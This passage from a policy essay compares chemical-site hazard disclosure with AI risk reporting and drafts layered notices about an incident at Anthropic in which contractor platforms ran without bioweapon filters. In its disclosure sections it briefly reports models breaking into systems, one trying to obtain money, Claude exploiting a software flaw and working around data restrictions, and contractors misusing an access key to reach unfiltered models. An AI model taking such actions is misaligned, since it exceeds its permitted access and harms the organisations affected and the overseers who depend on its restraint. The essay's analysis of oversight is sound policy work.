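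A reading room for AI risk reports could let outsiders see more than the public version without spreading it widely. It could hold accounts of incidents or the reasoning behind a risk estimate, but not instructions short enough to copy by hand. A visitor who copied a way around a model's safeguards might be able to use it from home, whereas someone who learns how far a gas cloud could travel still has to get into the plant to cause one.

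### Comparing chemical sites with AI developers

The table compares what the neighbours of a chemical site can learn with what an AI developer could tell the public.

| Information about a chemical site | Equivalent for an AI developer |
|---|---|
| What the site does | What its models do, including those that only staff use |
| Dangerous substances | Dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers |
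| Safety rules that apply and reports sent to the authorities | The same, where laws such as California's SB 53 apply |
| Main types of accident and the measures to control them | Scenarios and safeguards, with less experience to base them on |
| Date of the last official inspection | Date of the last outside review, if the developer allowed one |
| Where to learn more | A contact, which SB 53 already requires in transparency reports |
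| Who is in the danger zone | Often impossible to say |
| How people will get a warning | General emergency services, if anyone knows an attack is coming |
| What people should do | Depends on the attack, and often there is nothing useful they can do |
| Whether an accident could cross a border | Almost always yes |
| Pounds of toxic chemicals released each year | No single equivalent, though a developer can count some incidents |

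Developers could easily adopt the directive's plain language. The directive requires an explanation "in simple terms" of complicated chemical processes, and AI is not obviously harder to explain. A developer could tell the hospital patient that criminals might use its model to lock doctors out of her records, that this could delay her operation, and that its filters block many such requests but not all. This description would contain much the same information as item 8 of the Seveso list and would be more useful to her than the name of a threat model.

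Proof of inspection would be harder to provide because its value depends on the inspector's legal powers. Chemical inspectors have a legal right to enter a site, and the directive normally requires them to visit upper-tier sites every year. METR's reviews of Anthropic's Risk Report are also dated, but METR needed the company's cooperation. A developer could already publish the date of its last review, who did it and what they were allowed to see. For that date to mean as much as it does at a chemical plant, the inspector would need the right to enter without an invitation.

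### No neighbourhood to inform

The authorities in Rouen can draw a circle around the ammonia tank. Emergency services can send warnings to a similar area, as Italy does with messages to mobile phones (Protezione Civile's *What to know* describes the system). No such circle can be drawn for an AI model, because a model running in a data centre in Iowa might help a criminal in one country attack a hospital in another. For an engineered pathogen, the zone could be the whole world. The all-affected principle runs into the same difficulty.

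Some AI risks threaten a specific group, roughly as an industrial hazard threatens the people who live near it. Hospitals that use the same outdated software are exposed to the same attack even if they are a thousand miles apart. A developer or government agency could warn them directly, much as it would warn schools near a chemical plant, but it would first need to know which hospitals use the software.

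Living near each other also gives a chemical plant's neighbours political power, because they can go to the same council meetings and vote for the same councillors. Struckl and Wood note that communities may use risk information when they decide on new buildings or the expansion of a plant. People who live near an AI data centre have this power too, but they are no more likely than anyone else to be harmed by a cyberattack that uses a model running there.

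### No siren and no shelter

The French campaign's best result was that most people remembered to go indoors. That instruction works because toxic clouds behave fairly predictably and a building keeps some of the gas out. An AI risk report can't give most readers a comparable instruction. Staying indoors doesn't protect a patient when criminals attack her hospital's computers. If somebody releases a pathogen, readers should follow the public health authorities' advice, which would be much the same for a natural outbreak.

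People who run important services have more options. A hospital can update its software, keep backups that attackers can't reach, and practise working on paper. A patient's best protection may be a useful warning to the hospital's managers, even if she never gets one herself. She can use information about the danger to press for better safeguards, but that takes much longer than going indoors, and it only works if she and others do it before anything happens.

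### No simple measure of danger

Pounds of pollution are easy to count and compare, so companies can see whether they are doing better than last year. The danger from an AI model has no such unit. A developer can count incidents, such as break-ins by its models, but a year without any doesn't prove that a catastrophe is unlikely, just as an ammonia tank that has released nothing for 30 years can still suddenly burst and kill people.

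Counting incidents would still be worthwhile, but the TRI's history shows how counts can mislead. A developer might respond to a reporting threshold by classifying more incidents as minor, so that the published number falls while the models behave as before. A count can also rise because a company searched more carefully. Anthropic found a fourth case of unauthorised access only when it was preparing records for METR, so a less careful company would have reported three and looked safer. Readers would need to know how many records the company had searched, and how, to tell whether a low count reflected few incidents or a cursory search.

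## Choosing the audience, format and level of detail of an AI risk report

A safety researcher who reads a count of AI break-ins needs to know how thoroughly the developer searched for them, but a hospital patient would rather know whether one could happen at her hospital and who is trying to prevent it. One text can't serve both readers well. EU insurers will soon write their solvency reports in two parts for a similar reason. An AI developer has more kinds of reader than an insurer, so its report needs more than two parts.

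A layered report has a separate version for each kind of reader. The versions differ in length and vocabulary, but they draw on the same evidence and must be consistent about what happened and how bad it was.

### What each reader has to decide

People rarely use information that doesn't help them with a decision, so the design should start there.

| Reader | Decision | Facts needed | Length and form |
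|---|---|---|---|
| General public | Whether to press for better safeguards, and whom to ask | What could happen to them, how likely the developer thinks it is, recent failures, who checked | One page in everyday words; three sentences for a single incident |
| Workers | Whether to retrain or bargain with their employer | Which tasks the models can now do, and how quickly that is changing | Two pages a year for each broad occupation |
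| Exposed businesses and public services | Whether to change a system, a supplier or an emergency plan | Which systems are at risk, what an attack would do, what to fix first | A one-page alert sent directly to them, with a contact |
| Legislators | Whether to change the law or question the company | What failed, for how long, who could have stopped it, what the law requires, where experts disagree | One page, with references to the full evidence |
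| Investors | Whether to buy, hold or sell | Likely costs, lawsuits and lost business | A paragraph in the company's securities filings |
| Technical reviewers | Whether to accept the developer's estimate | Methods, sample sizes, uncertainty, what the public version omits | As long as necessary, in numbered claims |

The workers' version would need its own research, because Anthropic's Risk Reports cover only catastrophes. That version would fit better in something like Chakravorti's Public Risk Statement. The alert to hospitals is the only one the developer has to deliver, because a hospital manager probably won't find the relevant paragraph in a 186-page download.

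### Eleven months without filters

The clearest failure in Anthropic's August report is that the platforms where outside contractors rate and test its models were missing filters. This failure is a good test of the design.

According to The Next Web, Anthropic then had its model Claude Sonnet 5 read everything people had typed in that period. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to get dangerous answers. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming conversations. They found no clearly concerning misuse, but a handful of conversations were potentially dual-use, meaning that the information could serve legitimate or harmful purposes.

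Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. But outside vendors vetted the contractors, and Anthropic concedes that many vendors' screening was too weak to keep out someone planning an attack. It also says the discovery makes "other, similar issues unknown to us" more likely. Mowshowitz agrees that this is the right worry, since the mistake lasted so long and affected so many people.

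### The same failure for four readers

The drafts below are illustrations and not Anthropic's wording. The public notice has three sentences:

> From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 people hired through outside companies could use Anthropic's AI models without the filters meant to stop the models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. Anthropic has closed this gap and found no clear misuse when it searched the conversations, but it thinks there may be similar gaps it has not found. It now says the risk in February was higher than it told the public at the time. Anyone can send Anthropic questions or concerns at the address below.

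The brief for legislators fits on a page:

> Anthropic relies on filters to stop its AI models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters did not cover the platforms on which outside contractors rate and test the models. About 50,000 people had access and had about 133 million exchanges with the models. The same fault switched off the records that would have alerted the company. Anthropic later used another AI model to search the conversations. The search flagged 1,197, and the company attributes all but 62 to its own teams or to deliberate safety tests. Staff read those 62 and a sample of 30 tests, and found no clear misuse. The independent evaluator METR published reviews in October and November, but they cover other parts of Anthropic's report. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and many of their checks would not have kept out someone planning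 an attack. Anthropic thinks the gap is very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk. However, it has changed its rating of the risk from its models in February from "very low" to "low", and it thinks similar gaps may exist. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but it does not require an outside inspector to check that their filters are on. Legislators could ask Anthropic how soon it would notice another gap and whether the vendors now vet people properly. They could ask other developers whether they have looked for the same fault. They could also consider compulsory inspections, or a deadline for telling the public about failures like this one.

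An investor would read about it as a risk factor:

> Anthropic's safeguards have failed and may fail again. From May 2025 to April 2026, filters against biological weapons did not operate on platforms that about 50,000 contractors could use. Anthropic found no clear misuse, but its search may have missed some, and similar failures may exist. If someone used its models to cause serious harm, Anthropic could face lawsuits, regulatory action and a loss of customers, and the cost could exceed its insurance and assets.

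The technical entry is closer to a form than a story:

> From May 2025 to April 2026, one fault disabled both the blocking of harmful exchanges and the logging of flagged ones for all traffic on the human feedback platforms. The traffic comprised 133 million exchanges with about 50,000 people, most of whom could hold open-ended conversations. Claude Sonnet 5 screened every human turn and flagged 1,197 conversations, of which 757 came from internal teams, 378 from red-teaming and 62 from other sources. Human reviewers read all 62 of the others and 30 random red-teaming conversations. They found no clearly concerning misuse, but a handful of the conversations were potentially dual-use. The failure raises February's rating for known kinds of weapons from "very low" to "low". A related incident, in which contractors misused an access key, is reported separately. Vendors' names, system settings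 and the conversations themselves are withheld from the public, but outside reviewers may see all of these.

Only the last version lets a reader check how strong the evidence from the search is. An attacker could have used a red-teaming job as cover, and staff read only 30 of the 378 flagged red-teaming conversations. If those 30 were a random sample and staff found nothing, nearly one in ten of the 378 could still be a real problem, at the usual 95% confidence level. A reviewer would also ask how many harmful conversations the screening model fails to flag.

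| Fact | Public notice | Legislators' brief | Risk factor | Technical entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dates and the 50,000 people | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| 133 million exchanges | Dropped | Kept | Dropped | Kept |
| The missing records | Dropped | Kept | Dropped | Kept |
| No clear misuse found | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| How the search worked | Dropped | In outline | Dropped | Kept |
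| Weak vetting by vendors | Dropped | Kept | Dropped | Dropped |
| February's rating was too low | Kept, without the labels | Kept | Dropped | Kept |
| There may be similar gaps | Kept | Kept | Kept | Dropped |
| Possible cost to the company | Dropped | Dropped | Kept | Dropped |
| What the reader can do | A contact | Questions and legal options | Nothing | Ask to see what is withheld |

The public notice leaves out the 133 million exchanges because that number measures how much people used the models, not how dangerous the use was. Omitting the fact that vetting was weak is harder to defend, because a reader may assume that the 50,000 people were as trustworthy as Anthropic's own staff. A fourth sentence disclosing this might be worth the space.

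The technical entry is the longest in the table, but it omits both the vetting and the likelihood of similar gaps. Those two facts bear most on future risk, and a form with fields for scope, search and review has no obvious place for them. A real entry would also need a field for what the failure implies about the rest of the system.

### No figure like the solvency ratio

None of these drafts quantifies the danger itself, because developers have no agreed equivalent of the solvency ratio and no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate one.

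Anthropic does offer figures for one danger, a new kind of biological weapon much worse than Covid-19. According to Mowshowitz, the August report puts the chance that any one well-resourced group tries to develop such a weapon at 1–10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1–10%, and the chance that somebody then releases the weapon, deliberately or by accident, at 5–20% per decade. With ten such groups:

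lowest estimate = 10 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000 per decade

highest estimate = 10 × 0.10 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02, or 1 in 50 per decade

The figure of ten groups is an assumption, but it reproduces both ends of the range Mowshowitz quotes. The highest estimate is 400 times the lowest. Policyholders would learn little from an insurer that reported its solvency ratio as somewhere between 1% and 400%. Mowshowitz also thinks several of the inputs are far too low.

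A legislator can still do more with this range than with the word "low". A 1-in-50 chance per decade of something much worse than Covid-19 would justify a lot of spending on prevention. She can ask an expert which of the three steps affects the estimate most. She should also ask how much of the risk comes from AI, since some groups might try to make such a weapon without it. Anthropic describes misalignment risk only in words, so the short versions should say plainly that the company has not put a number on it.

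### How people read words like "rare"

Even people who agree on a phrase can mean different things by it. The American intelligence analyst Sherman Kent recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he and his colleagues had written that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia in 1951 was a "serious possibility". When he later asked his colleagues what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

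The public's interpretation of a risk description can be much further from what its author intended. Knapp, Raynor and Berry (2004), in *Comparison of two methods of presenting risk information to patients about the side effects of medicines*, told 120 British heart patients about pancreatitis, a side effect of the statins they were taking. Some read that it was "rare", which European guidelines define as affecting fewer than one in 1,000 people. On average, they put the chance at 18%. Patients who were given a number instead put it at 2.1%, still too high but much closer. Those given the word also thought worse of the medicine.

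Climate scientists have had a similar problem. In reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, "very unlikely" means a chance of less than 10%. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) tested such phrases on people in 24 countries. They found that readers took the phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the scientists intended, and that printing the numerical range beside the words reduced the misreading.

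These results may not carry over exactly to AI. Patients may trust a leaflet in a medicine box more than a company's rating of itself, and a global catastrophe is harder to imagine than pancreatitis. But given the experiments, it is risky to publish "very low" alone and expect readers to guess the order of magnitude. A developer that uses the phrase should print a range next to it, and preferably also a count of people, such as "between 1 and 400 in 20,000".

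### When a summary contradicts its source

An abridged version can be wrong even if its author is careful. The abstract of *Evaluation Cards*, a paper about better reporting of AI tests, mentions 10 interviews and 101,843 test results, but the main text mentions 12 and 101,955. The most likely explanation is that someone updated one and forgot the other. A company that writes four versions of a report, and corrects its ratings as it learns more, will have many chances to make the same mistake.

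Some contradictions are subtler. Mythos 5's review of the draft misalignment section described one part as "more reassuring than the full record supports", according to The Next Web. Anthropic published the report without fully addressing this criticism. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic several times concedes an objection in the report and then reaches the same conclusion as if it hadn't. A summary of only the conclusions would leave out these concessions.

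*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to trace a short claim back to its evidence. The researchers built a public tool that collects results from AI benchmarks, which are standard tests of what models can do, and links each score to a record of what was tested and how it was scored. For instance, a claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on a mathematics test called MATH leads to a particular version of the test, then to its advanced questions, then to the scoring rule, so a reader can see that the score covers only part of the test. In a risk report, each sentence of the public notice could similarly link to a numbered claim in the technical entry. If the claim changed, the developer would know which sentences to rewrite.

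The tool presents the same records in two modes, one for researchers and one for policy readers. Both can show whether a report omits settings needed to repeat the test, how complete the documentation is, who ran the test, and whether different organisations' scores are comparable.

Readers need these warnings. Reuel and colleagues examined results across 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, and 96.5% of those results lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce them. Only one party had reported on 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs, so a policy reader who sees a single impressive score from a developer usually has no second score to compare it with. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold about half the time.

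To design the tool, Reuel and colleagues reviewed 52 papers and interviewed 12 technical evaluators, engineers and policy specialists from nine organisations. They asked each person which details were essential to their work and which were merely useful, and the answers varied with the kind of reader. Ten of the 12 raised or discussed the problem that a single score hides differences within a test. The interviews are good evidence that professionals want different views of the same facts, but they can't show whether those views lead to better decisions. All 12 people also worked with AI or AI policy. The policy mode is probably closer to the legislators' brief than to anything a patient would read.

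### What attackers could learn

Attackers can read every public version of a risk report, including those written in simple language for other audiences, so sensitive information can stay secret only if it is withheld from all of them.

Anthropic already gives some facts only to the readers who need them. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, or worked around restrictions on data. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. The public text doesn't name the organisations, partly to avoid exposing their weaknesses, and it gives less detail than it otherwise would. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency, so the people who could repair the websites learned which ones were involved.

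A useful rule for deciding how much detail to publish about a weakness is to ask whether it still exists. Anthropic closed the gap in its filters in April, so an attacker gains nothing from reading about it in August. Weak vetting at a vendor may take longer to fix, so the company can disclose the problem in the public version without naming the worst vendors or explaining how to get past their checks. Once a company has closed a gap and searched for misuse, it also has little security reason to hold the news for its next scheduled report.

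Companies withhold material for commercial reasons too. In its April report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it had removed some text because publishing it would reveal commercially sensitive information "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public benefit". Anthropic judges that benefit itself, though it asks internal and external reviewers to comment on the redactions.

### Readers who understand but can't act

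*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies three mistakes that lawmakers make when they require AI companies to disclose their training data. The analysis also applies to risk reports.

They call the first mistake the specification gap, which occurs when a law requires disclosure of facts that don't serve its purpose. California's AB 2013, for example, makes developers of generative AI publish high-level summaries of their training data, including whether it contains personal information. But a woman who wants to know whether a company used her medical blog needs a yes or no about that blog. Risk reports have the same problem when a developer publishes test scores for people who want to know whether their hospital is in danger. Designing disclosures around what readers need can close much of this gap.

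The enforcement gap is the difference between what companies must disclose and what anybody can verify. Shen and colleagues point out that most statements about training data are extremely hard to check by studying only the finished model. The contractor platforms show that safeguards can be hard to check for a similar reason. Someone who tested Anthropic's public products during those eleven months would have found filters, and could easily have concluded that the company's account of them was complete. An inspector with access to the contractors' platforms might have discovered that it was not, which no rewording of a public notice would have revealed.

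Finally, the impact gap is the gap between disclosure and any change in what companies do. The patient might understand the three-sentence notice perfectly and still be as exposed as before. A better format mainly improves understanding, the second step of the action cycle, and for the third step she needs something she can do with the information.

### Giving readers a way to act

A reporting channel would be most useful to people close to the technology. In April 2026 Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors had obtained an access key and were using models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview without its biological filters. The Next Web reports that the company contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it. The access had been open for several weeks, so the company's own monitoring seems to have missed it. Some of the 50,000 people on the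 unfiltered platforms may have noticed the models answering questions they should have refused. All of them should know where to report that and be able to do so without risking their jobs. The patient is much less likely to witness a failure, so the channel would protect her mainly through other people's reports.

Consultation would give her a more direct say. Under the Seveso rules, people can comment before the authorities approve a new chemical site or a major change to an existing one. AI developers make comparable decisions when they redefine which dangers require stronger precautions. Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of weapons once covered models that could "significantly help" an attacker, but now covers only those that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. According to The Next Web, the August report says that Anthropic's models may give relevant attackers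 significant help but don't meet the new threshold.

A company can have good reasons to relax a rule. Mowshowitz, who would prefer companies to keep to their thresholds, accepts that nobody would write strict rules if they could never relax them. But before making the change, the company could publish the old text, the new text and its reasons, and wait a month for objections. It would then have to explain itself while the explanation might still matter, without having to give every objector a veto.

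Legislators' questions show why a duty to answer is needed. In a letter of 10 August, the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic had not released the logs of its models' break-ins. After Anthropic replied, Casar still wanted to know whether anyone had warned it beforehand, how one of its models had tried to obtain money, and whether it could confirm that the three incidents it had disclosed were the only ones. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

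A law could set a deadline for companies to answer questions from a legislature or public agency, and require them to give a reason for anything they withhold. A company with millions of users can't be expected to reply to each person individually, but members of the public could ask together. The British government responds to petitions on Parliament's website that attract 10,000 signatures. The law could also require a developer to answer any question about physical danger that gets similar support.

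Liability for false statements would make the answers more reliable. Investors can sue over a false prospectus, but a patient who believes a false public notice usually can't, since she didn't buy anything because of it. California's SB 53 partly fills this gap by forbidding frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. This exemption matters because penalising Anthropic for correcting its February rating would teach other developers to keep quiet.

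Even with these measures, the patient can't leave as a policyholder can, but she and the people who act for her have a better chance of getting a dangerous practice stopped. An official with the power to inspect and order changes would still do more for her than a right to ask questions.

### Will plain summaries become advertising?

A company that writes a friendly page about its own dangers will be tempted to make itself look good. Shen and colleagues cite the legal scholar Monika Zalnieriute, who argues that "transparency-washing" can benefit large technology companies by creating an illusion of real change. A short text is easier to slant than a long one, because the author can omit an awkward fact and say there was no room for it.

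But plain language can be unflattering. Axios told its readers that the risks of the most serious harms were "still low — but not as low as the last time", which is short and easy to understand but not especially good publicity. To get similar sentences from a developer, a regulator could require the public version to describe failures and changes for the worse before safeguards, and to include every correction to an earlier rating. The European Commission already prescribes some of the wording in insurers' summaries.

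The opposite worry is that a notice about biological weapons will frighten people for no purpose. Vague words may be more frightening than figures, as they were for the heart patients. Admitting uncertainty also seems to reduce trust less than companies may fear. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments, one on the BBC News website. Showing people a range around a number reduced their trust in the number and its source only slightly, while verbal statements of uncertainty reduced it more. The experiments mostly concerned topics such as unemployment and migration, so a report about possible mass death could produce a stronger reaction. Some alarm would be appropriate if the danger were real, but the notice should not cause more than the facts justify.

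### Testing the text before publication

A developer can find out what people understand from a notice by asking them. Drug companies do this in the EU, where they must test the leaflets in medicine boxes on potential patients. Under the European Commission's guideline, a leaflet is satisfactory if 90% of participants can find a given piece of information and 90% of those can show that they understand it, so about 16 people in a group of 20 must do both.

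To test the notice about the filters, a researcher could ask 20 people with no background in AI whether the gap is still open, whether Anthropic found clear misuse, and whether it is sure there are no other gaps. She could also ask what they would do if they were worried. If six thought that contractors had built a weapon, or that Anthropic had proved they hadn't, the company would have to rewrite the notice. Twenty people are enough to catch a misleading sentence, but not to measure how the public would react. Someone other than the developer should choose the questions, because an easy test would let a misleading notice pass.

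A clear but inaccurate notice can pass a comprehension test, so an independent reviewer also needs to compare the short versions with the full evidence. Financial auditors similarly read the rest of a company's annual report for anything that conflicts with the accounts. The reviewer wouldn't have to repeat the whole risk assessment and could probably finish before publication.

The reviewer must be free to disagree in public, without a veto like the one Anthropic had over the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues, who expect different terms in future. The developer should have to print the reviewer's objection next to the summary, in equally plain words, for the sign-off to be useful to the patient.
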